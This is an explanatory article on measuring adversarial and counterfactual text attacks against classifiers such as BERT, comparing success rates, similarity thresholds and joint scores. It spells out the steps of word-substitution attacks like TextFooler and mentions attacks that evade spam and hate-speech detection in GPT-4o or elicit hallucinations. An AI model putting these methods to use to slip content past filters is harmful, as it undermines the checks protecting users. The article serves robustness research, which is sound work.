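# Measuring Evasion and Meaning Preservation Together in Adversarial and Counterfactual Text

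## What adversarial and counterfactual texts are, and what counts as success

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed set. Some classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, some sort news stories by topic, and some decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. They learn from labelled examples and are often sensitive to wording in ways that readers are not. Researchers probe that sensitivity by rewriting texts and running the classifier again. An adversarial text is a rewrite meant to make the classifier err while the correct label stays the same. A counterfactual text is a small rewrite meant to change either the label the classifier predicts, which helps to explain the prediction, or the correct label, which helps to test or train the classifier.

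Anyone with access to the classifier can easily count changed predictions by running it on the original and edited texts. But a changed prediction is an error only if the original label is still correct for the edited text. That depends on what the text means, which running the classifier can't determine.

Counting changed predictions gives the same score to rewrites that keep the original meaning and rewrites that don't. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of each, both from film reviews. The target classifier, the model that the rewrite is supposed to mislead, was BERT, a 2018 language model with further training on short reviews. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but predicted positive when "film" was changed to "films". The new sentence is slightly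 odd but still negative, so the new prediction was wrong. The other review was originally positive, with the sentence "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." An attack program replaced three words to make the ending "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. That prediction is reasonable, because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms and "motorbike" makes no sense here.

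### Four cases

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) offers a notation that separates the two reviews. For a text *x*, *f*(*x*) is the label that the target classifier predicts, and *O*(*x*) is the true label, which is the one a competent reader would give or the facts determine. If the classifier is right about the original, a rewrite can change the prediction, the true label, both or neither.

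| | True label stays | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changes** | Adversarial text: the classifier is now wrong ("film" to "films") | The classifier has followed a change of meaning (arguably "riveting" to "baffling") |
| **Prediction stays** | Failed attack: the classifier is still right | Missed change of meaning: the classifier is now wrong |

The classifier errs in two of the four cells. Chen and colleagues call a text in the top left "fickle", because the model changes its output too easily, and one in the bottom right "obstinate", because the model keeps an output that should have changed. In their obstinate example, from a task of spotting duplicate questions, BERT correctly classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of another question about that difference. When "sameness" replaced "difference", BERT still predicted a duplicate,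 and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. In the top right cell, a classifier that starts out right and changes its output along with the true label must be right again if there are only two labels, but with three or more its new output can be wrong.

Counterfactual texts are not confined to one cell. An explanatory counterfactual, for example, can be anywhere in the top row. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, define one as an edit that makes the classifier output a chosen different label, whether or not the true label changes. In their example, the writer of a letter promises to meet Ann at the train station, and a model answers that she is travelling by train. Their program edits the letter so that the meeting takes place at her home, on foot, and the model's answer becomes "on foot". Most readers would change their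 answer too. An edit that changed only the model's answer, by exploiting a quirk of the model, would also satisfy the definition and might be more useful for debugging.

A label-changing counterfactual can be anywhere in the right-hand column. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The true label changes by design, so the test is whether the model's prediction changes too. It often did not for a recurrent network trained only on original reviews, which had an accuracy of 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised reviews, where chance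 is 50%. BERT's accuracy fell less, and training the recurrent network on both kinds of review raised its accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews.

Reducing one of the two errors can also increase the other. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on natural language inference (the sentence-pair task) while randomly swapping in synonyms, a standard defence. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11%, but that of an antonym attack, which tries to change the true label without changing the prediction, rose from 56% to 63%. They explain that an antonym swap that changes the label can lie closer to the original than a synonym swap that preserves it, so a model that learns to ignore all nearby changes also learns to ignore the antonym. The figures are approximate, because a synonym swap can change the true label and an antonym swap can leave it unchanged. For example,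 "The weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" implies outdoor activities whether the weather is good or bad. Even so, a study that counted only changed predictions would have shown the defence's benefit and missed the increased vulnerability to antonyms.

### Why text has no imperceptible change

The idea of an adversarial example comes from work on images. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe the standard case, in which noise too faint to see makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The altered picture still clearly shows a panda, so an attack on an image succeeds if the classifier fails and the original and altered pictures look alike. For text, Xu and colleagues also require the rewrite to read fluently and keep its original label.

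A pixel's brightness can change by less than the eye can detect, but a reader can see any change to a word, even from "film" to "films" or "movie". As Morris and colleagues put it, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Words also make it harder to use the usual method for attacking images, which changes the input in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest. Applying the same change to the vector that represents a word usually produces a point that matches no word. The attacker then has to move to the nearest real word, which may be some distance away.

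A small edit can also change the meaning a lot. Adding "not" reverses a verdict, and Xu and colleagues point out that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial if the label did not have to be preserved, since replacing "amazing" with "awful" would be enough. They regard whether a label survives as "inherently a human decision", and none of their automatic measures covers it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) holds that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Its attack therefore leaves the existing paragraph unchanged and appends a new sentence, which must not contradict the correct answer.

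### How a word-substitution attack works

Most attacks on text classifiers have nevertheless relied on small edits, especially synonym swaps. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ran against BERT and several older networks in *Is BERT Really Robust?* These models are tiny by present standards, but the procedure is still the usual template. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees the classifier's predictions and confidence scores but not its internal workings. For a text *X* with true label *Y*, the attack runs as follows.

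1. Rank the words. The program deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier. A word's importance is the drop in confidence, *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) − *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*X* without the word). If the deletion alone changes the prediction, the program adds the gain in confidence for the new label. It skips words such as "the" and "when".
2. Propose substitutes. For the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors whose makers had pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
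3. Filter. It drops candidates with a different part of speech, puts each of the others into the sentence, and drops those for which an automatic similarity score falls below a threshold.
4. Query the classifier with every version that is left.
5. Stop or continue. If any version changes the prediction, the program returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that most lowers the confidence in *Y* and goes back to step 2 with the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

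On short film reviews, this reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing about one word in six and using 166 queries per review. Much of the drop comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Some of the results are good paraphrases, such as "engineered circumstances" for "contrived situations" and "fully estranged" for "totally estranged from reality". Others change the meaning. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", "shows" was replaced with "testify", which can be a synonym but not in this sense.

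Jin and colleagues want human readers to give the rewrite the same label as before, but no reader takes part in this loop, and their formal definition of a valid adversarial example requires only a changed prediction and a similarity score of at least ε. The similarity filter is a proxy for preserved meaning, and its setting affects the result. Without the sentence-level check, BERT's accuracy dropped further, to 6.2%. The exact setting is also hard to determine. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the lowest permitted similarity between a word and its substitute, while Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack. The attack's prose description compares each new version with the source text, but its pseudocode compares it with the version from the previous step, which would let small changes in meaning add up. According to Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really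 Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, the check covers only a window of words around the latest swap.

Later attacks mostly vary the parts of a common pipeline. Chiang and Lee describe these parts as a transformation, which proposes substitutes, and constraints, which are pass-or-fail tests for the rewrite. Some attacks take their substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and others use a language model to fill in a blanked-out word.

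### The basic measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a rewrite that changes the prediction and meets the study's constraints. Researchers normally attack only texts that the classifier got right, so the drop in accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% under TextFooler is a success rate of about 87%. For counterfactual texts, the corresponding measure is the *label flip rate*, the share of rewrites that change the prediction.

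Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either. *perturber* (2026), a tool that introduces mistakes a real user might make, altered the wording of multiple-choice questions but left the answer options unchanged. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers from each language model tested but barely affected accuracy, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

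An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a word or sentence. Items with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v** is **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖‖**v**‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *Word-embedding cosine* compares a word with its replacement, and *sentence-embedding cosine* compares the original text, or part of it, with the rewrite. TextFooler gets its sentence vectors from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), a pair of models that turn any English string into a fixed-length vector.

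*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a version of BERT trained first on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentence pairs from Wikipedia, then to predict how people rate a sentence against a reference. *chrF* needs no training. It counts the short runs of characters that two texts share and combines precision and recall in one number. BLEURT had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of machine translations from 2017, compared with 0.58 for the variant chrF++. However, those were ordinary translations, not sentences a program had found by searching for text that fools a classifier.

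*Edit distance*, usually Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Ross and colleagues count these edits in words and divide by the length of the original to measure minimality, their term for how little a counterfactual departs from its source. Changing "film" to "films" is one edit in a 10-word text, so it scores 0.10. The motorbike review has three edits in 13 words, so it scores 0.23. Edit distance measures the size of a change but not its effect, so inserting "not" into either text would add only one edit.

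*Perplexity* measures fluency. A language model, often GPT-2, assigns each of the text's *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability *p* given the tokens before it, and perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*). Lower values mean more predictable text. A fluent sentence can score very well even if it means the opposite of the original.

### Two opposite uses of "validity"

A valid rewrite is one that preserves the meaning or the correct answer in work on adversarial text, but one that changes a label in work on counterfactual text. Chiang and Lee count preserved meaning among the basic criteria for a valid adversarial sample, and in the reading-comprehension attack an added sentence is valid if the correct answer still stands. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines validity as the share of rewrites for which the classifier outputs the desired new label.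 *Macro* (2026), which covers counterfactuals in several languages, also measures validity by changed predictions.

A result in *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) shows how far apart the two senses are. The paper compared several ways of generating counterfactuals, including PWWS, an attack that swaps in WordNet synonyms. On film reviews, PWWS scored a validity of 28%, against 93% for rewrites by people. That is a poor score for a source of counterfactuals, but a synonym attack is supposed to keep the true label, so a good one should score roughly this low.

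Even within work on counterfactuals, the label that changes may be the text's true label or a model's prediction. Treviso and colleagues require the true label to change, but they measure this with an off-the-shelf classifier, which can be wrong. *DISCO* (2022) uses human annotators, and its "soft label flip rate" is the share of rewrites whose annotated label differs from the original one. *Macro* computes its "soft label flipping rate" entirely from a model's own predictions, so the two rates are not comparable despite their similar names. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a smaller inconsistency. It calls a counterfactual valid if the prediction reaches a chosen target label, but its formula counts any change of prediction. This makes no difference for reviews that are either positive or negative, but with four news categories, a sports story that was meant to become business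 counts as a flip even if the model labels it world news.

The word is therefore clear only when the label it refers to is named. Adversarial text must keep the true label, while counterfactual text must change either the predicted or the true label.

### Three ways to count success

An adversarial rewrite is a joint success if it both evades the classifier and preserves the meaning. There are three views on how to measure this. The first, on which Morris and colleagues built their framework, is that a rewrite must preserve the meaning to count as a success. The second is to combine evasion and similarity in a single score, so that a loss of meaning reduces the credit for a changed prediction. The third is to report the flip rate and average similarity side by side, so readers can weigh them.

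## Meaning preservation as a condition of success

On the first view, a rewrite succeeds only if it evades the target classifier and passes every test of meaning and form the researcher has set. A rewrite that fails any of these tests counts as a failed attack, even if it changes the prediction.

The argument for being this strict is that researchers attack a classifier to find its errors, and the "baffling" review arguably did not reveal one. Partial credit would also let an attack make up for lost meaning with more evasion, which would reward the easy trick of replacing praise with criticism. A strict condition also produces a number that is easy to interpret, since it is the share of texts for which the attack found a real error. That interpretation holds only if the tests are sound, and making them sound is most of the difficulty.

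### Goal function and constraints

Morris and colleagues put the view into a general form. Let *F* be the target classifier, *x* a text that it classifies correctly and *x*<sub>adv</sub> the rewrite. The goal function *G*(*F*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>) is true if the attack has achieved its aim, which may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Each constraint *C*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>) is true if the rewrite passes one test against the original. The attack succeeds on *x* if it finds a rewrite that makes all of these true:

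*G*(*F*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>) and *C*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>) and … and *C*<sub>n</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>)

The classifier appears only in the goal function, so a researcher can tighten or relax the constraints without touching the rest of the attack.

Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint and show how a rewrite of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" could violate each. A semantics constraint requires the meaning to stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day". A grammaticality constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how many characters may change, for example through a maximum edit distance, and rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". A non-suspicion constraint requires that the text not look altered. It rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning but would not pass as Shakespeare's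 wording.

The constraints on an adversarial text depend on the attacker's situation. A plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone distributing illegal PDFs needs to preserve the content, but the readers are complicit and won't mind signs of tampering. The semantics constraint is usually meant to preserve the true label, but the label can change even when the meaning doesn't. If the task is to distinguish Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

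### How readers rated two attacks

Morris and colleagues then checked whether two well-known attacks, TextFooler and a 2018 attack built on a genetic algorithm, met the constraints their designers had aimed for. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of rewrites, recombines the most promising ones and makes further random changes. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated 100 successful rewrites. They saw the original and the rewrite side by side, with the differences highlighted, and scored their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

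The wording of the question affects how people judge the texts. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the one word that differs reverses the meaning. Asking about similarity therefore favours any attack that changes only a few words.

The rewrites did little better on the other constraints. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic attack's than in the corresponding originals. Some were errors that people almost never make, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a mix of original short film reviews and TextFooler rewrites correctly judged whether they were real or computer-altered 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

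### Setting thresholds from human ratings

Morris and colleagues tested how well TextFooler would perform if its outputs met its constraints. They left its search unchanged and tightened its filters, using human ratings to choose the settings.

Morris and colleagues first asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, the researchers raised TextFooler's minimum word-embedding cosine from 0.5 to 0.9, which reduces the largest allowed angle between the two vectors from 60 degrees to about 26. With that fixed, they generated rewrites at minimum sentence-embedding cosines from 0.95 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 rewrites per level. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the rewrites preserved the meaning. This value can't be compared directly with TextFooler's sentence threshold,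 because the sentence vectors came from a version of BERT tuned for judging similarity, whereas TextFooler had used the Universal Sentence Encoder. Finally, the researchers used LanguageTool to reject any rewrite with new grammatical errors.

They called the stricter attack TFAdjusted. The table gives its results against BERT on long film reviews (IMDB), reviews of businesses (Yelp) and short film reviews (MR).

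| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, original constraints | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, strict constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Meaning rating out of 5, original constraints | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating out of 5, strict constraints | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

On two datasets of sentence pairs, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. Workers also found the new rewrites harder to spot, identifying them with 58.8% accuracy. The Yelp rating was still just below the proposed minimum, so one threshold did not suit every dataset. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. However, the lower success rate does not by itself show whether good rewrites are rare or this attacker is bad at finding them.

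The constraints also matter when researchers use adversarial texts for training. If a rewrite has changed the true label, adding it to the training data under the old label teaches the classifier a mistake. TextFooler produced 7,382 rewrites from 9,595 MR training reviews, while TFAdjusted produced only 825. Morris and colleagues trained BERT with each set added, using five random seeds. TextFooler's rewrites lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Wrong labels on many of TextFooler's rewrites could explain this, but its set was also nine times larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewrite quality. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, although Jin and colleagues had reported that such training improved robustness. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds and suggest that the earlier result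 may have come from a single lucky run.

### Separating the search from the constraints

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's three filters one at a time to see which most reduced the attack's success rate. On MR, success rose from 10.6% to 11.6% without the grammar check, to 28.7% without the sentence threshold and to 52.9% without the word threshold. The order was the same on the other four datasets. On IMDB, removing only the word threshold raised success to 87.1%, slightly above the original TextFooler's rate, even though the sentence threshold stayed at 0.98. Most of the drop in success from TextFooler to TFAdjusted therefore comes from rejecting loose synonyms.

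This makes it risky to compare attacks that use different constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the genetic attack had achieved, but only because TextFooler's constraints were looser. It accepted substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on MR under identical constraints. With TextFooler's loose constraints, its own search succeeded on 91.1% of reviews and the genetic search on 95.0%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search was more successful in both cases, though it used over 40 times as many queries. Switching search methods changed the success rate by at most four points, compared with more than 80 for switching constraints.

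The paper reports two baseline success rates for TextFooler on MR under its original constraints, 86.6% in the main results and 91.1% in the comparison of search methods. The 4.5-point gap is tiny compared with the effect of the constraints, but it is larger than the 3.9-point gap between the two searches, which is a reason to be cautious about their ranking.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, took the separation further by comparing search methods within three search spaces. They define an attack's search space as the set of all rewrites that its substitutions can produce and its constraints allow. Against BERT on MR, a beam search that kept the eight best partial rewrites at each step succeeded on 21.8% of reviews when the substitutes were neighbours in a word-vector space, 65.8% when they came from WordNet, and 81.2% when they came from HowNet, a database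 that breaks words down into units of meaning. The choice of search method mattered much more in the larger spaces. Success rates across methods ranged from 17.0% to 21.8% with word-vector substitutes, but from 48.8% to 82.4% with HowNet substitutes. The genetic algorithm beat the beam search in only one of 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, though it used more queries in 11 of them.

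Yoo and colleagues also found that the search itself can produce text that violates the constraints. The original genetic algorithm combined two acceptable rewrites without checking the result, so they added a check.

### What depends on the threshold

A weakness of the strict view is that the success rate depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. For one BERT classifier and one dataset, Morris and colleagues obtained rates of 10.6%, 28.7%, 52.9% and 86.6% just by varying the filters, so each rate reflects the filters as well as the classifier.

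A pass-or-fail test also treats near misses as complete failures. At a threshold of 0.98, a rewrite that scores 0.979 counts the same as one that says the opposite of the original. And because the score is automatic, it can pass bad rewrites and reject good ones. Among ten randomly chosen MR reviews that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Several of the TextFooler rewrites that TFAdjusted excluded were bad, such as the one that changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But TFAdjusted also failed on a review in which TextFooler had only changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. Its one successful rewrite changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", which is arguably worse.

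The 0.98 threshold also doesn't guarantee that each rewrite preserves meaning by Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires the rewrite's own average rating to be at least 4. They chose 0.98 because the ratings reached 4 when averaged over all the rewrites at that level. A group with an average of 4.06 can include many rewrites rated 3 if others are rated 5, so some of the counted successes may fail the definition. The ratings are also an imprecise standard because the judges often disagreed. Of the ten judges who rated each of the original attacks' rewrites, only about five on average chose the same answer, and this rose only to 5.6 at the 0.98 threshold.

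Dropping the filter and letting readers decide which of the loose attack's successes count would underestimate how often the attack can succeed, although it would count joint successes directly. TextFooler stops as soon as a prediction changes, so if its first successful rewrite is a bad one, it never looks for a better one. A constraint inside the search makes it keep looking. Readers can't check every candidate, because the search may test thousands for a single review, so some automatic filter is unavoidable. Defenders of the strict view reply that researchers should calibrate the filter on readers once and then apply it unchanged to every attack. The absolute success rate would still depend on the threshold, but the comparison between attacks would be fair.

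Some evidence supports this reply. Morris and colleagues tuned their thresholds on TextFooler's search. When they applied the same filters to the genetic search, readers rated its rewrites 4.11, compared with 4.06 for TextFooler's. The calibration carried over to a different search, but both searches used the same kind of synonym, so this is little evidence about attacks that rephrase whole sentences.

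A threshold doesn't carry over from one similarity score to another, though. Yoo and colleagues set a minimum of 0.9 for three measures: word-embedding cosine, a token-matching score called BERTScore, and the angular similarity of sentence embeddings. They did so because Morris and colleagues had found that high thresholds worked well, but the earlier ratings supported 0.9 only for words. On the usual definition of angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, a value of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95. This is looser than the 0.98 that readers' ratings had supported for sentences, and it comes from a different encoder. Without new ratings, nobody can tell whether 81.2% in the HowNet space and 21.8% in the word-vector space refer to rewrites of equal quality.

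The problem of near misses has a simpler remedy, which is to report success at many thresholds. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) does this for attacks on models that describe images. With *s*<sub>i</sub> as the similarity score for example *i* out of *N*, it defines

ASR(τ) = (100/*N*) Σ 1{*s*<sub>i</sub> > τ}

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and it plots the result for τ from 0.1 to 0.9. In that setting a high score means that the model's description came close to what the attacker wanted, so only the format applies to text. For a text attack, the condition would be that the prediction changed and the similarity to the original exceeded τ. A reader who distrusts the chosen threshold could then look up another one.

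### Attack papers of 2025 and 2026

Few recent attack papers calibrate a threshold for meaning against readers' judgments and hold it fixed across attacks, and some have no such threshold. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present GAversary, a new genetic attack that places no constraint on part of speech or similarity. They compare it with BAE and A2T, which screen substitutes for context or synonymy. Against a small convolutional network on MR, GAversary cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. GAversary also changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE and 14% for A2T. Singh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and recommend their attack where fidelity to the text matters less. But the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from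 the genetic search and how much from the missing constraints, two effects that Morris and colleagues had separated six years earlier.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the strict view by making evasion the constraint and meaning the thing to improve. The attack maximises a quality score, made up of similarity and fluency, on condition that the prediction changes and the number of queries stays within a budget. Xu and colleagues used a similar design in 2020, when they tuned each attack to lower a classifier's accuracy to the same fixed levels, roughly 90%, 80% and 70% on Yelp reviews, and then compared the quality of the rewrites. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but the success rate no longer measures whether meaning survives. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6% on MR with a budget of 100 queries. When ten volunteers labelled the rewrites of 50 reviews,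 they gave the original label 70.4% of the time for LBA and between 62.8% and 67.5% for four rival attacks. If the volunteers' figure held for all of LBA's successes, its success rate would be about 66% when counting only rewrites that kept the original label. Some of the shortfall is probably ordinary disagreement about short reviews, since GPT-4o matched the official label for only 91.5% of the unaltered ones.

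Where recent papers do set a limit, it is often a setting of the attack, with no link to what readers accept. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define success to include a maximum distance between the two texts, and they set it at 0.15 as one hyperparameter among several. Their results are success rates alone, as high as 99.1% against BERT on IMDB. The limit in *PivotAttack*, by Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), isn't even constant. It caps the share of changed words at

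*h* = min(*h*<sub>max</sub>, *h*<sub>base</sub> + *B*/*L*)

where *B* is the number of queries left and *L* the number of words in the text. In a 20-word review, the cap stays at its maximum until fewer than 20 queries remain and may then tighten, so whether a rewrite is acceptable can depend on how late the program finds it. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses a similarity threshold as a stopping rule, at which the program gives up editing a text. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) takes its categories of constraint from TextAttack, the toolkit in which Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, but the set of constraints varies with the attack.

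*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does report success at more than one threshold, using similarity scores from a judge model. On spam messages and hate speech, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often with a threshold of 7 than with a looser one of 5. Rescoring a fixed set of rewrites couldn't produce this result, because a higher threshold can only remove successes. The threshold must also affect which rewrites the attack produces, so the figures show how the attack adapts to a stricter filter and are not points on a curve like the one above.

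The closest recent work to the strict view concerns question answering. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, rephrase a user's question so that a language model gives an answer that its source documents don't support. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer to the original question was faithful to the documents, its answer to the rewrite is not, and the two questions entail each other. A judge model checks entailment in both directions. This replaces the arbitrary cut-off with a yes-or-no question that people can also answer. Two people applied the same rubric to 150 examples, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them on equivalence was 0.68 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

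Even so, the conditions are not entirely equal across attacks. Some attacks generate thousands of candidates, which makes it impractical to have the judge check each one, so they use an embedding threshold during the search and apply the judge only at the end. One of them, AutoDAN, succeeded on at most 11% of questions with any of the five open models. SECA, which uses language models to check equivalence during the search, reached 61%. Part of that difference may come from how well each attack's check during the search predicted the judge's final decision. The attack with the highest rate, 81.5%, leaves the question intact and appends up to three tokens. Sharma and colleagues treat the result as equivalent because the added tokens carry no content, but they caution that it is not strictly comparable with the others.

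## One score for evasion and meaning

A joint score gives a rewrite that changes the prediction more credit the closer it stays to the original, so nobody has to choose a similarity cut-off. A rewrite that would have fallen just short of a cut-off still gets most of the credit, and a researcher can't raise an attack's result just by loosening a filter.

Researchers can also use a single score to rank attacks with different strengths. When Guo and colleagues compared the quality of rewrites, they left out any attack whose success rate was more than 20% below the others, to keep the comparison fair. An attack that succeeds only on easy texts can seem to preserve meaning very well if its failures don't count. With a joint score, such an attack can stay in the ranking and lose points for its failures.

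A program can also optimise a single number. *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (2018) recommends one "for ease of tuning and model selection", and *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation* (2018) uses one to train a program that rewrites reviews with the opposite sentiment. The reward is the harmonic mean of a classifier's confidence in the new sentiment and BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either part is, so the program gets little reward for copying the review or for writing something unrelated to it.

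Researchers have built joint scores by adding, dividing and multiplying, and the choice affects which attack comes out ahead.

### Adding source similarity and target loss

Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), proposed a sum for attacks on machine translation. A translation model has no label to flip, so they measure how much worse its output becomes. Let *x* be the source sentence, *x*′ the rewrite and *y* a human reference translation. The model translates *x* as *y*<sub>M</sub> and *x*′ as *y*′<sub>M</sub>. With *s*<sub>tgt</sub> as the similarity between the reference and a translation, the relative loss of quality is

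*d*<sub>tgt</sub> = (*s*<sub>tgt</sub>(*y*, *y*<sub>M</sub>) − *s*<sub>tgt</sub>(*y*, *y*′<sub>M</sub>)) / *s*<sub>tgt</sub>(*y*, *y*<sub>M</sub>)

or zero if the translation did not get worse. Dividing by the original quality makes language pairs comparable, since French-English translations start from a higher score than Czech-English ones. The joint score adds the similarity between the two source sentences:

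*S* = *s*<sub>src</sub>(*x*, *x*′) + *d*<sub>tgt</sub>

Both parts lie between 0 and 1, and the attack succeeds if *S* is greater than 1. Subtracting *s*<sub>src</sub> from both sides of *S* > 1 gives *d*<sub>tgt</sub> > 1 − *s*<sub>src</sub>. The right-hand side is the similarity the source sentence has lost, so the attack succeeds when it damages the translation more than it damages the source.

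The cut-off is odd because leaving a sentence unchanged scores about the same as replacing it with an unrelated one. An unchanged sentence has a source similarity of 1 and a target loss of 0, which gives a score of exactly 1. An unrelated sentence also scores about 1, because its source similarity is near 0 and its target loss is near 1. Any attack that scores below 1 therefore rates as worse than no attack.

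Michel and colleagues tested three attacks, each of which replaced three words per sentence. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the model's vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack chose from the ten words closest to the original in the model's embedding space. The character-swap attack scrambled the letters inside a word until it was no longer in the vocabulary. These are the averages for French-English translation with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that read whole words:

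| Attack | Source similarity | Target loss | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Character swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |

Character swaps were the only attack with an average *S* above 1 for every language pair and model. The ranking of the other two attacks is harder to justify. The unconstrained attack turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", where the new word means "building". It still ranks above the nearest-neighbour attack because the extra damage to the translation outweighs the lower source similarity. Against an LSTM that split words into pieces, its *S* was 1.005, just above the threshold.

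The ranking also depends on the similarity score. Michel and colleagues used chrF for both source sentences and translations, after comparing three candidate scores with human ratings. Raters judged similarity in meaning from 0 to 5 for 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. The table gives the correlations, including those for METEOR, which matches stems and synonyms as well as exact words.

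| | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF's lead over METEOR was statistically significant in French but not in English. Even in French, its correlation of 0.586 with the ratings accounts for only about a third of their variation. The correlation was weakest for character swaps, the winning attack, at 0.383, compared with about 0.60 for the other two attacks. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that chrF may favour character swaps, since a scrambled word shares more runs of letters with the original than a synonym does. When they measured source similarity with METEOR, the nearest-neighbour attack came out ahead of character swaps in Czech and German, though not in French. But chrF can also score typos too low. It gave "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" only 0.545 against "C'était en Juillet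 1969", though any French reader would recognise the misspelled sentence.

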